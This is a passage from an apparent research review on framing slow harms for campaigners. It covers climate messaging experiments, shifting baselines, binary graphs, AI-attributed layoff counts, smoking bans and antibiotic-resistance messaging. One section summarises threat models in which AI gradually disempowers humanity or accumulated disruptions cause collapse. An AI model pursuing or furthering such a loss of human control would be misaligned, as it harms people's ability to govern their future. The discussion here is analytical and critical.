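This gives 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 96 possible statements. Participants saw two randomly chosen statements at a time and picked the one that would make them more likely to support policies to tackle climate change. Researchers call this a conjoint experiment. An ingredient's score is the share of its appearances in which people picked the statement containing it. A score of 0.5 means the ingredient made no difference, because each statement would win half the time by chance.

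In Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, statements about "now" did better than chance (0.5) and statements about 2050 did worse. In China the date made no detectable difference. The preference for closeness in time did not seem to extend to personal effects. Statements about effects on "you personally" did worse than chance in Germany, India and the United Kingdom, and made no clear difference in China and the United States. Statements about the world did better than chance in every country except the United States, where the result was unclear.

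In three of the five countries, the advice to "make it immediate and personal" would have been right about immediacy but wrong about the personal appeal. Perhaps people think of climate policy as something a government does for everybody, and a personal appeal leads them to ask what they will get out of it. Dasandi and colleagues did not test that explanation.

The preference for "now" also may not be entirely about risk. The date in each statement applied to climate policies as well as to climate change, and half of the statements described opportunities. Someone who picked an opportunity available now over one in 2050 may have wanted the benefits sooner.

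The date had no effect on the participants campaigners most need to persuade, those who were not concerned about climate change (a quarter of the American sample and less than 17 percent elsewhere). Most other message elements also had no effect on this group, but messages about opportunity or health did influence their choices.

### Letters, scenarios and tournaments

Large studies that test many messages at once show how attempts to reduce psychological distance compare with other approaches. In the 63-country tournament by Vlasceanu and colleagues, reducing psychological distance raised belief in climate change the most, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 2.9 points out of 100. Writing a letter to a child raised policy support the most, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 3.2 points.

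Belief in climate change was already high, at nearly 86 points out of 100, which left little room for it to rise. Skeptics had the most room, but the effects across the tournament were largely limited to people who were not skeptics.

The tournament also can't isolate the effect of time, because researchers who try to reduce psychological distance generally try to make climate change feel closer spatially and socially as well.

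The letter, like the distance exercise, appeared to reduce tree planting. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each intervention took, five of the eleven increased planting, including a message about scientific consensus and one about changing social norms. Neither the letter nor the distance exercise was among them.

The letter has since been tested twice more. Goldwert and colleagues included it as a benchmark in their American study of climate advocacy because it had done well in the tournament. It seemed to raise public advocacy, such as sharing a video or promising to attend a march, but the effect was not statistically significant after they corrected for the large number of comparisons. Among Democrats, it raised financial advocacy, a combined measure of donations and promises to move money out of banks that fund fossil fuels, more than any other message did, by about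 7 points on a 100-point scale.

The other test used letters from the future instead of letters to it. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) had American parents of children aged 15 or under read about two versions of 2050, one with little climate action and one with a great deal. A third of the parents read a dry policy report. Another third read the same material as an AI-written letter from a person living in 2050. The rest supplied their child's name, age and location, picked an avatar, and received letters that their child appeared to have written as an adult.

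The letters made parents feel more empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for a package of climate policies. The letter from the parent's own child did no better than the letter from a stranger. Donations of a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity were 3 to 4 percentage points higher after the letters, a difference that could be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, the letters also seemed to make the good future less believable.

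This null result comes from an analysis of only the 1,654 parents who opened both scenarios. Powdthavee and colleagues had planned this restriction in advance, but it left 659 people in the report group and only 480 in the group with letters from their own child, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. If policy support in the tournament had a standard deviation of about 25 points, the 2.6-point gain from writing a letter would be about d = 0.10, which a study of this size could easily miss. The tasks also differed, because a parent who writes to a child has to come up with reasons to act, while one who reads a letter from 2050 only has to judge whether it is convincing.

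All three groups read about 2050, so the experiment cannot show whether a nearer date would have worked better. *The limits of alarm* (Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia, 2026) reports two experiments in Spain with the same limitation, since both kept the date at 2100 and varied the severity of climate change. In the first, 3,019 people saw a graph of global temperature that ended somewhere between 1.5 and 4 degrees Celsius above pre-industrial levels. The text with it forecast 15 percent more extreme weather in the mildest version and 200 percent more in the worst. Participants then rated, from 0 to 10, their support for state spending on measures such as renewable power plants and for raising taxes to fund it.

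People who saw the catastrophic version were no more willing to support either than people who saw the mild one. A second experiment with 3,997 people held the warming at 2.5 degrees and mentioned floods, heatwaves or other events, again with no consistent effect. Rodon and colleagues suspect that 2100 felt too remote, which may be right, and suggest that future researchers try local and immediate impacts. Other researchers have already tried these many times, and the 2023 review found that those experiments mostly failed.

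A good climate message has an effect of about 2 or 3 percentage points, whether or not it is about distance. Voelkel (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 points, and none increased donations. Voelkel told Reinhart and Pobis (2026), for *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*, that a short message is more like one session of physical therapy than like surgery. They also report that the message about scientific consensus had the strongest effect on the belief that temperatures have risen.

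### Looking back instead of ahead

A campaigner can also make climate change present by comparing today with the past. In 2016 the psychologists Matthew Baldwin and Joris Lammers reported that conservatives expressed more concern for the environment when messages compared its present state with its past instead of its possible future. The idea was attractive because campaigners might narrow a bitter political divide just by changing the point of comparison. It also seemed plausible that people who value tradition would want to restore something they had lost.

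Stanley, Klas and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism*, repeated the comparison in two studies, with 535 and 1,102 Americans, using images that contrasted the present with either the past or the future. Neither study found a difference in policy support. In the first, conservatives who saw the past images became more certain that climate change was real. The second did not replicate that effect, and liberals who saw the past images became less certain. Stanley and colleagues call this the first evidence that a temporal frame can backfire.

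Messages that look back to the past work in some studies and fail in others. Herberz, Brosch and Hahnel (2023), in *The impact of perceived partisanship on climate policy support*, propose that this happens because readers treat the tense as a clue about the speaker. Across three experiments with 2,012 people in total, participants judged a messenger who talked about the past to be more conservative than one who talked about the future. Conservatives thought better of the past-focused messenger and message, while liberals thought worse of both. Support for climate policy rose among conservatives, but results among liberals were mixed.

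The time frame made a difference only when participants also learned which party the messenger belonged to. Herberz and colleagues think that naming a party makes readers think in partisan terms and notice subtler signs of allegiance. If so, a message about the past could fail in one experiment and succeed in another because of what else participants had read about its source. The effect would also have little to do with the timing of the harm, and a speaker could get a similar response with any other phrase that sounds conservative.

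The most direct evidence for framing climate change as a future risk comes from Binelli and Loveless (2025), in *Environmental actions, support for policy, and information's provision*. They asked 2,621 Americans about seven climate policies, such as higher taxes on fossil fuels, and about personal actions, such as buying an electric car. Before answering, 596 of them used an interactive map to see how the climate of their own city would change over the next 60 years, and 669 used a similar map of the previous 60 years. The rest matched party mascots to parties or went straight to the questions. The map of the future increased both policy support and personal action the most, among Republicans as well as Democrats.

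But the maps also differed in the size of the change they showed, and the map of the future compared the chosen city to a real place that already has the predicted climate. Someone who chose Indianapolis on the map of the past learned that winters had become 2.8°F warmer and 17 percent wetter. The map of the future showed that the city's climate would come to resemble that of Jonesboro, Arkansas, where winters are 52 percent wetter and 11.3°F warmer, four times the temperature increase on the map of the past.

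This makes the experiment a poor test of timing alone, but a realistic test of the choice campaigners face. When a harm is growing, it really will be worse in the future, and a campaigner who describes only what has happened so far leaves out the larger harm. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Rodon and colleagues showed participants in Spain a much worse future and found no effect. The American map showed participants their own city, while the Spanish graph showed a global average, so perhaps a large change has to be local to have an effect. To find out, researchers would need to vary the size, place and date of the change separately.

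### Why the results disagree

The sharpest conflict is between Dasandi and colleagues, whose participants preferred "now" to 2050, and Fesenfeld and Rinscheid, whose participants were not swayed by the date. Both findings can be true, because people can prefer one message without changing their support for a policy. For example, if 100 people will always support a carbon tax, and 60 of them choose a message about today over one about 2050, the message about today scores 0.60 but support for the tax does not change.

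Dasandi and colleagues knew that their participants had no way to express opposition, so they repeated the analysis excluding everyone who was unwilling to pay anything for climate policy. The results barely changed. This check accounts for opponents who had to pick a message anyway, but not for committed supporters like those in the example.

The forced choice also draws attention to the date by showing participants "now" beside "2050", while participants in an exposure experiment see only one date and may not think about it. Since most people believe that climate change is already happening, they may reject a statement that places it in 2050 because it seems mistaken, without finding the other statement any more persuasive. People rarely read two versions of a warning side by side in ordinary life, so the exposure experiment is the better guide to what a campaign would achieve.

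Much of the remaining disagreement arises because studies measure responses that require different amounts of effort or sacrifice. Agreeing that climate change is real takes almost no effort, supporting a policy in a survey takes a little more, and giving up money or time takes more again. The Climate Advocacy Lab, which advises climate campaigners, notes in a summary of persuasion tests that researchers had more success changing beliefs than attitudes to policy. In the 63-country tournament, the gloomy material that increased online sharing the most appeared to reduce tree planting. Reducing distance will therefore tend to look useful in studies that measure belief and useless in those that measure donations.

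Messages can change behavior that takes effort or money. In Goldwert and colleagues' study, a message that presented protecting the environment as patriotic raised the odds that participants would write a real letter to their representative by 27 percent. An appeal to keep America's natural treasures pure increased donations the most. Neither message relied on the timing of the harm.

Fesenfeld and Rinscheid also found that information about how changes in people's own consumption could cut emissions increased support for the costly policies on meat and cars. The information gave readers a reason for the policy they were being asked to accept.

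## Why slow change goes unnoticed, and what makes it visible

People often can't see a slow harm even after someone points it out, although campaigners who say the harm has already begun assume they can. People adjust their idea of what is normal as conditions change, so they compare a bad year with recent years that were nearly as bad. Even someone who notices the overall change usually can't show that it caused a particular loss, such as a failed harvest or a rejected job application.

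### How quickly odd weather becomes normal

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline syndrome" among his colleagues. Each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as natural, and so missed declines that had taken longer than a career. With weather, people seem to change their idea of what is normal within only a few years.

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. The researchers used a list of weather words to find tweets about the weather, then compared the number in each county each week with how far the temperature was from that county's 1980s average for the same week. Because some counties had warmed a lot since then while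 others had hardly changed or had cooled, the researchers could see whether people still remarked on unusual temperatures after living through several unusual years.

Unusual cold in cold weeks at first led people to tweet more about the weather, but after about five consecutive years of such cold it no longer did. Unusual heat in hot, humid weeks seemed to lose its novelty even sooner, though that estimate is less precise. People appeared to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

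Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped talking about extreme temperatures because they had adapted, for instance by buying air conditioners and warmer coats, and no longer minded. They measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these tweets gloomier after five to ten years of exposure, so people had stopped talking about conditions that continued to make them unhappy.

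The paper models the baseline as a weighted average of past temperatures. If T(y) is the temperature in year y, the baseline is

B(y) = w₂T(y − 2) + w₃T(y − 3) + … + w₈T(y − 8)

where the weights add up to 1. Suppose the temperature rises by a steady g degrees a year. The gap between this year and the baseline is then always g × L, where L is the average age of the weather in the baseline. With equal weights, L is five years, so warming of 0.05°C a year feels like a quarter of a degree above normal after ten years. It still feels like a quarter of a degree after eighty years, when the real increase has reached 4°C. People in this model notice how fast the temperature is rising, but not how far it has risen.

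When the researchers applied their estimated baseline to 40 simulations of a high-emissions century, American temperatures stayed only slightly above what people would consider normal. On average, 26 percent of years would have felt cooler than expected. Climate Central (2019), a climate news organization, applied the study to one recent winter and reported that people in 159 of 239 American locations perceived more cold weeks than there were.

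Tweets show what people find worth mentioning, which may differ from what they believe or want a government to do. Moore and colleagues checked the link to belief in climate change only roughly, and they call the results initial. They also looked only at average temperatures. Unlike a mild February, a flood or wildfire can become a focusing event, and it may be harder to get used to.

This study did not cover jobs, but the same arithmetic would make it harder to draw attention to a slow decline in hiring. If people judged the job market as they seem to judge the weather, then by 2031 they would be comparing it with the years 2023 to 2029, all of which come after the release of ChatGPT.

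### The lake that stopped freezing

Showing people the whole record at once, in a form that makes the change obvious, can help counter a shifting baseline. Liu, Snell and colleagues tested this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025). They told 799 Americans about Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters where people skate on the lake. Some saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen in each of those winters. The researchers generated 18 pairs of graphs, and the two graphs in each pair had the same correlation with time, so neither showed a stronger trend.

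Participants then rated, from 1 to 10, how much climate change had affected the town. The average was 7.5 for people who saw the freeze record and 6.6 for people who saw the temperatures (d = 0.40). With a difference of that size, a random member of the freeze group would give a higher rating than a random member of the temperature group about 61 percent of the time. The freeze group also thought the temperature had changed more (7.3 against 6.6), even though only the temperature group had seen the temperatures. Adding a trendline to the temperature graph did not remove the difference in perceived impact.

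The effect was slightly larger with data from five real lakes (7.8 against 6.7, d = 0.49), but the choice of lakes favored the freeze records. Liu and colleagues chose the lakes whose freeze records had the strongest trends, then looked up temperatures for the same places, where the temperature trends might have been weaker.

They think the freeze record works by creating an illusion of sudden change. In another experiment, they asked 398 people whether the data departed sharply from the usual pattern at any point. There was no such point, because the underlying rate of change was constant. Yet 73 percent of people who saw a freeze record reported one, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. In both groups, people who reported a break also rated the impact of climate change higher. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since people who already think the impact is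 large may be quicker to see a break.

An ideal statistician would be prone to the same illusion. To decide whether a temperature record contains a break, the statistician has to consider both the average and how much individual winters vary around it. A few warm winters near the end may be ordinary variation, which hides much of the gradual warming. A freeze record has no separate measure of variation, only a probability of freezing. When a long run of frozen winters gives way to mostly unfrozen ones, a sudden drop in that probability looks like a good explanation. A computer model that followed this reasoning placed the supposed break with more confidence in freeze records than in temperature records. Its confidence in temperature breaks also rose when the researchers made it assume too little variation.

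Emotion may explain part of the effect too. When another 200 people saw the same yes-or-no data, labeled either "froze" and "did not freeze" or "above 29°F" and "below 29°F", the wording mattered mainly when the trend was unclear. Participants who gave higher ratings may also have been responding sensibly to a real consequence that the temperature graph left out. A town known for skating loses something when its lake stops freezing, while a slightly warmer winter may do it no harm.

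These experiments measured how serious people thought the change was right after they looked at a single graph. They did not measure support for any policy, and the climate studies give plenty of reason not to assume that support would follow. Liu and colleagues also don't know whether people would get used to yes-or-no graphs after seeing many of them. They recommend showing both kinds of graph together where possible, so readers can see that the change was gradual.

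### Slow harm that ends in catastrophe

Some researchers think gradual harm from AI could end as badly as a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control over their future without any AI system plotting to seize it.

They argue that economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well because people vote and choose what to buy, and because these institutions can't run without human work. For example, a government funded by taxes on wages needs its citizens to be productive and reasonably cooperative. If AI does most of the work, the government can rely on taxes on AI profits instead and has less reason to listen to voters. Companies that profit from AI can also spend money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. As people lose economic influence, they become less able to defend their political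 and cultural influence. In the worst case, they can no longer get enough resources to stay alive.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to have trouble noticing this because it could look like prosperity. Workers' share of American national income has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. In one version of the scenario, it falls gradually toward zero while people grow richer through investments, government payments or a basic income. That decline would be even harder to notice than a warming climate, since people in Moore and colleagues' study remained unhappy about the weather. A remedy such as a basic income would replace lost wages, but it may also make people dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

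*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but add up to a significant total. In her example, set in 2040, fake videos, hacked household devices, mass surveillance and the loss of nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have together weakened society.

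Kasirzadeh's scenario includes a visible event, but only at the end, when it may be too late for a focusing event to help. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario may never include one.

If either argument is right, the shortage of junior jobs could be both a present harm and an early step toward a catastrophe, and a campaigner could truthfully describe it either way. But while payroll records can show the early step, that firms are hiring fewer young people, they are not evidence that governments will stop needing their citizens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both scenarios, points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. They also assume that voters would fail to stop the process while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies and states would be under pressure to use AI or fall behind their rivals. This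 is plausible, but it is a prediction about politics that nobody can check yet.

### Counting jobs lost to AI

The most obvious way to make job losses visible is to count them. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded 21.2 million layoffs and discharges in 2025, or about 1.77 million a month. By these figures, companies attribute roughly one in 350 layoffs and discharges to AI.

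A campaigner could also choose a figure that makes AI look far more important. Companies attributed 28 percent of the job cuts they announced in November 2026 to AI, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks such announcements (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). The firm counted 692,510 announced cuts in the first eleven months of the year, or about 63,000 a month (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). That is a small fraction of all layoffs, since most employers lay people off without a public announcement.

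| Measure | Average per month | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs that companies attributed to AI | About 5,000 | Reduced hiring, and cuts where nobody mentioned AI |
| All announced job cuts, 2026 | About 63,000 | Most ordinary layoffs |
| All layoffs and discharges, 2025 | About 1,770,000 | The reasons for them |
| Goldman's estimate of jobs lost to AI, net of gains | About 11,000 | Industries that AI has not yet affected |

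The count of 208,000 leaves out the main way AI seems to affect young workers. As Lichtenberg notes, it includes a job only if a company announced a layoff and named AI as the reason, so it excludes hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The payroll gap among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring, so most of it would not appear in a count of layoffs even if AI caused all of it.

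The count can also be too high. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that such figures record the reasons employers give and don't independently measure the cause. Employers may blame AI to avoid admitting that sales are down. They may also honestly attribute cuts to AI when it isn't doing the workers' jobs, as when a company fires designers to pay for computer chips. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, told reporters in April that companies were spending the money for those roles on AI, whether or not it was replacing the workers.

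The monthly figures are also erratic. Companies cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026 and for only 1,265 in October, before the total rose to about 21,000 in November. Campaigners who used the May figure would have had trouble defending it by autumn. Some of the cuts counted as present losses have not happened yet, because companies announce plans as well as completed layoffs. Procter & Gamble, for instance, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

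Opponents can respond to the 208,000 figure by citing Goldman's estimate that construction work connected with data centers is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, and say that AI has created more jobs than it has destroyed. The layoff count alone isn't enough to rebut that claim. But the two figures don't cancel out, because one counts announced layoffs and the other is an estimate against a trend, and a laid-off copywriter can't easily become an electrician.

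A better count would still not identify the people harmed. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 junior jobs, and the number of jobs falls by 19 percent, the size of the gap Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. Then 119 people are rejected instead of 100. If AI caused the whole fall, 19 of them would otherwise have been hired, but nobody can tell which 19. With no other information, the chance that any one rejected applicant is among them is 19/119, about 16 percent. A journalist who interviews one rejected applicant and blames AI will probably be wrong about that person, even though AI did reduce the number of jobs.

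### Comparisons and thresholds

Comparing groups over time from a fixed starting date is probably the best way to deal with both obstacles. A chart of young people's employment since late 2022, in jobs more and less exposed to AI, gives readers a constant baseline. It also helps with attribution, because a recession or a rise in interest rates would probably affect both groups to some extent. This improves the evidence but may not make people act on it. Stanley and colleagues' images of past and present did not change support for climate policy.

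A yes-or-no record could make the comparison easier to grasp. The nearest equivalent of the frozen lake might be a record of whether each large employer in a town hired any school leavers or graduates that year. Like the lake, this is a real event with consequences that people care about, and anyone can check it. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that it would make the decline seem more serious than an employment curve does, although they tested only climate data. (Experiments on job-loss messages have mostly varied other things.)

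A loss of influence that people don't feel may produce no such event to record. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how complex legislation has become. These measures would be useful to officials, but news that AI's share of GDP rose again is unlikely to alarm many people.

Yes-or-no records are misleading when the threshold is arbitrary. Unemployment of 10 percent is not different in kind from unemployment of 9 percent, as ice is from water. American unemployment was 4.1 percent in October 2026. A chart of whether it had passed 10 percent, the low end of Amodei's forecast, would have shown "no" every month while the gap for young workers grew from 15 to 19 percent. With a low threshold, the answer can keep changing. If campaigners had set one at 10,000 AI-attributed layoffs a month, the answer would have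 been yes in May, no in October and yes again in November.

The illusion of a sudden break can also mislead people about causes. Readers who think they see a break will look for something that happened at that moment, and for junior jobs they will find the release of ChatGPT. But some of the divergence occurred before generative AI was widely used, so a chart that exaggerates the break would also exaggerate AI's effect on those jobs.

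Thresholds are hardest to defend for gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of any tipping points as an open research question, and Kasirzadeh leaves others to work out the values of her critical thresholds. A campaigner who put the point of no return at 40 percent automation would be making the number up.

People can still set a threshold in advance to guide their future decisions. A legislature could commit now to paying for retraining if the employment gap for young workers reaches 25 percent. The figure would be a political choice, and honest campaigners would present it as one. But legislators would have chosen it before they got used to a gap of 24 percent.

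## Public health: message experiments and two policy histories

Smoking damages the lungs over decades, and bacteria become resistant to antibiotics over millions of prescriptions. People get used to slow harms like these, and health campaigners have long tried to make them feel immediate. Psychologists have tested some of the campaigners' methods, but mostly by asking whether people would see a doctor or change a habit. To learn how framing affects rules and budgets, we have to look at how governments came to restrict smoking indoors and what they have promised to do about drug-resistant infections.

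### "Every day" and "every year"

A journalist wrote in 2001 that tobacco smoke killed 440,000 Americans each year. She could have given the same rate as 1,206 each day. In *When a Day Means More than a Year*, Chandran and Menon (2004) tested whether this choice changes how people judge a risk. Drawing on construal level theory, they expected "every day" to make a hazard feel nearer and more concrete, even though both versions describe the present.

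In their first experiment, 46 undergraduates read about mononucleosis, a viral illness spread through kissing. Some read about risks that occur every day and others about risks that occur every year. Neither version gave figures. On average, the "every day" group put their own chance of catching it at 22 out of 100, and the "every year" group at 5. The groups' estimates for the average undergraduate differed much less (26 and 21). The daily version seems mainly to have weakened the students' belief that they were safer than everybody else.

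A second experiment tested messages about cell phone radiation on 64 undergraduates. The students rated their own risk at 68 in the daily version and 26 in the yearly one. That difference works out to about d = 1.7, more than eight times the typical difference O'Keefe and Hoeken found between two versions of a message. An effect that large is hard to believe from a study that changed "year" to "day" and tested a few dozen students.

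The students also read about precautions. In the yearly version, they were more interested in learning about the problem when the precautions were easy, such as using a hands-free device, than when they were harder, such as keeping calls short. In the daily version, difficulty made no difference.

The third experiment comes closest to comparing near and far harms, because half of its 153 participants read about heart disease striking "tomorrow" or "a year from now" instead of every day or every year. When the text was about succumbing to heart disease, the nearer versions raised intentions to take steps such as seeing a doctor or exercising from 3.7 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale. When it was about avoiding heart disease, they lowered intentions from 3.8 to 3.4. This makes some sense, since good news that feels close leaves people less to worry about. A campaigner who says both "it's happening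 now" and "we are beating it" might therefore make the audience less worried than before.

The effect becomes unreliable when a message includes numbers, as most real warnings do. In one small experiment, 48 people judged cancer a greater risk when they read that it kills 36,500 people every year than when they read that it kills 100 every day, presumably because 36,500 is the bigger number. In a larger experiment, 770 English adults aged 45 to 54 read how many people get a diagnosis of bowel cancer every year, every day or every hour. The unit made no difference to how risky they thought the disease was or whether they intended to go for screening. The daily figure persuaded more of them to read about prevention (57 percent, against 46 percent for each of the others), but people in the daily group were the least likely to answer all the comprehension questions correctly.

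### Near and distant consequences

Other researchers have varied how soon a message says the consequences of a recommended action will arrive. In *Temporal framing and the decision to take part in type 2 diabetes screening*, Orbell and Hagger (2006) told 210 adults, with an average age of 53, about a proposed screening program and varied whether the good and bad consequences of taking part would come soon or much later. People who habitually focus on immediate consequences were more persuaded when the benefits came soon and the drawbacks late, while people who habitually think far ahead were more persuaded by the reverse. The same pattern appeared in an experiment on bowel cancer screening with 220 people.

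Discounting can explain the first group's response but not the second's, because people who discount the future should not want benefits to come later. Perhaps people who think far ahead pay most attention to what a message places in the distant future, and so like a message that puts the benefits there. Orbell and Hagger's analysis fits this explanation, since the balance of readers' positive and negative thoughts during the message accounted for its effect on their intentions.

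Across 39 pairs of health messages from 22 studies, this trait did not reliably change the effect of timing, so the results don't support sorting an audience by it and sending each half a different leaflet.

On average, messages about near consequences have a slight advantage over messages about distant ones. *Disentangling the Effects of Temporal Framing on Risk Perception, Attitude, Behavioral Intention*, a meta-analysis of 97 results from 6,808 participants, estimates the advantage at r = 0.066, or about d = 0.13. It appeared for perceived risk and intentions, but not for attitudes or behavior. It was larger for messages about smoking and drinking, and for messages that gave specific times.

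Timing may not fully explain even this small difference, because the short-term effects of smoking are things like bad breath and a cough, while the long-term effects are cancer and heart disease.

These outcomes are also mostly personal, and intending to quit smoking is different from supporting a smoking ban. A smoker may want to quit and still oppose a ban, while someone who has never smoked can vote for a candidate who promises one. We can therefore learn little from the experiments about the later stages of policy uptake.

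### How second-hand smoke became a reason for rules

Campaigners often cite smoking as proof that a new frame can produce new laws. The British health research charity Wellcome does so in its 2019 communication guide, *Reframing resistance*. The guide points out that the facts about smoking were widely known by the 1970s, but that governments began to impose tight restrictions only in the 21st century, as debate turned from smokers' rights and smokers' own health to passive smoking.

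In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Congress responded with warning labels and later banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, but it left people free to smoke almost anywhere. In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking women whose husbands smoked heavily had higher rates of lung cancer. He had followed more than 90,000 wives for 14 years. The Surgeon General concluded in 1986 that secondhand smoke causes disease in healthy non-smokers, and in 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency classified it as a human carcinogen.

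Smoking bans spread over the same years. The United States banned smoking on short domestic flights in 1988 and on nearly all domestic flights in 1990. California's bars went smoke-free in 1998, Ireland's pubs in 2004 and England's in 2007.

Timing can't be what distinguished the waiter's risk from the smoker's, because both were exposed to smoke immediately and cancer lay decades ahead for both. A campaigner could still describe the shift in focus from smoker to waiter as a future harm becoming a present one, by comparing the smoker's eventual cancer with the smoke the waiter was already breathing.

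The victim had changed, however. Smokers could argue that risking their own lungs was nobody else's business, but that argument doesn't justify exposing a waiter who never agreed to the risk and would have to quit his job to avoid it.

Motorcycle helmet laws address a harm that is immediate and gruesome but falls mostly on the rider. In 1976 Congress stopped penalizing states that had no helmet law, and many states soon repealed or weakened theirs, as riders argued that the choice was their own. An immediate harm to people who had chosen the risk therefore did not keep existing rules in place, whereas a delayed harm to bystanders led to stricter ones. Two cases don't settle the matter, but they suggest that the change of victim mattered more than timing.

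Timing may still have played a part. Minnesota restricted smoking in public places in 1975, six years before Hirayama's study. Non-smokers could already notice some of the harm themselves, because smoke stung their eyes and made their clothes smell. That probably made the later news about cancer easier to believe.

The electorate was changing too. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 25 percent in 1990, so each year a ban had more potential supporters and would inconvenience fewer people. The inconvenience was also small, because smokers could step outside.

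### Ten million deaths later, or a million now

Antimicrobial resistance develops when bacteria and other microbes evolve to survive the drugs used against them. In 2014 the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked the economist Jim O'Neill to review the problem. O'Neill's team warned that resistant infections could kill 10 million people a year by 2050 if governments failed to act. The review also estimated that they already killed 700,000 people a year, so campaigners had both a future and a present figure from the same source. The future figure was about 14 times as large, and it often appeared in headlines.

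Researchers have since revised both figures. Resistance caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019 and played a role in 4.95 million, according to estimates that Sirota and Juanchich cite in *Seeing an apocalyptic post-antibiotic future lowers antibiotics expectations and requests* (2024). The first estimate includes only people who would have survived if the same infection had responded to drugs. The second also includes people whose infection might have killed them anyway. The methods differ from O'Neill's, so the increase from 700,000 to 1.27 million doesn't show that deaths nearly doubled.

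The forecast has since shrunk. The Trinity Challenge's *New global study reveals strong public support for action on antimicrobial resistance* (2026) gives a total of up to 39 million deaths from 2025 to 2050, or about 1.5 million a year. The earlier figure of 10 million was for a single year. An average year in the new forecast is only a little worse than 2019. Describing resistance as a future harm to convey its full size therefore makes much less sense than it did in 2016.

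### What Wellcome's tests found

Wellcome's guide advises campaigners to "focus on the here and now". For the project behind it, researchers surveyed 12,169 people in Britain, the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Thailand and Kenya, and ran 18 focus groups. Survey respondents read short statements and rated how much each one made them feel that antibiotic resistance was a priority. A statement's score is the percentage who answered "to a great extent" or "to some extent", minus the percentage who answered "a little" or "not at all". If everyone answers, a score of 54 means that 77 percent gave one of the first two answers.

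| What the statement was about | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Danger to vulnerable people | 67 |
| Danger to the next generation | 62 |
| A great problem, but one we can do something about now | 60 |
| A return to the "dark ages" of medicine | 57 |
| An "antibiotic apocalypse" | 56 |
| 700,000 deaths a year now, as many as live in a named city | 55 |
| 10 million deaths a year by 2050 | 54 |
| A great problem, with nothing about a solution | 50 |

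The two death counts come closest to testing present against future framing, and they showed no clear difference. At least 4,000 people saw each statement, so a gap would have to be roughly three or four points to stand out from chance. The present version also had the advantage of comparing the deaths to the population of a city in the respondent's own country. It seems more likely that people took both numbers to mean "a lot" than that nearness made up for the present number being 14 times smaller.

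The advice about the here and now comes mainly from the focus groups. An American participant thought the problem would not affect many people for at least ten or twenty years, and participants in India were confident that scientists would solve it. These responses are good reasons to worry about distant dates. But one of the British participants whom Wellcome quotes in support of the advice wanted a future date, asking whether there was a tipping point, as with climate change, and how many years were left before it.

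In two other places in the guide, Wellcome favors the focus groups' reactions over the survey scores. Messages about the apocalypse and the dark ages scored fairly well, but focus group participants compared them to clickbait, and some in India and Japan didn't know the word "apocalypse". The statement about vulnerable people scored highest of all, but Wellcome recommends against that approach because participants disagreed about who counted as vulnerable and felt less involved themselves.

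Focus groups are a sensible way to check whether people understand a word, but a poor way to find out what changes opinions, because the participants are few and talk in front of one another. The survey isn't much better for measuring opinion change, because respondents had to judge a message's effect on themselves, which Graham and Coppock found people do badly.

Wellcome was less careful in publicity than in the guide. Its press release, *Stop talking about the 'antibiotic apocalypse', report warns*, said that headlines about death counts and catastrophic projections "did not inspire people to take immediate action". The survey measured how important people felt the issue was, not what they did. In a Medical Xpress article, *Talking about the 'antibiotic apocalypse' is alarming, not persuasive* (2019), Wellcome's head of campaigns recommends a headline about cutting-edge cancer treatments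 failing as superbugs rise over one about superbugs killing 10 million people by 2050. The first headline is in the present tense, but it also mentions cancer and leaves out the statistic, and the mention of cancer alone could explain the preference.

Doctors who treat resistant infections have their own reasons to like the advice. The infectious disease physician Helen Boucher told CIDRAP, for *Experts urge better antimicrobial resistance messaging*, that hospitals were already denying some patients care because of infections that doctors couldn't control, and that she had seen this message get through to people. Her account is specific and true of the present, and people may respond to it as much because it describes patients as because the harm is already happening.

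### Randomized tests

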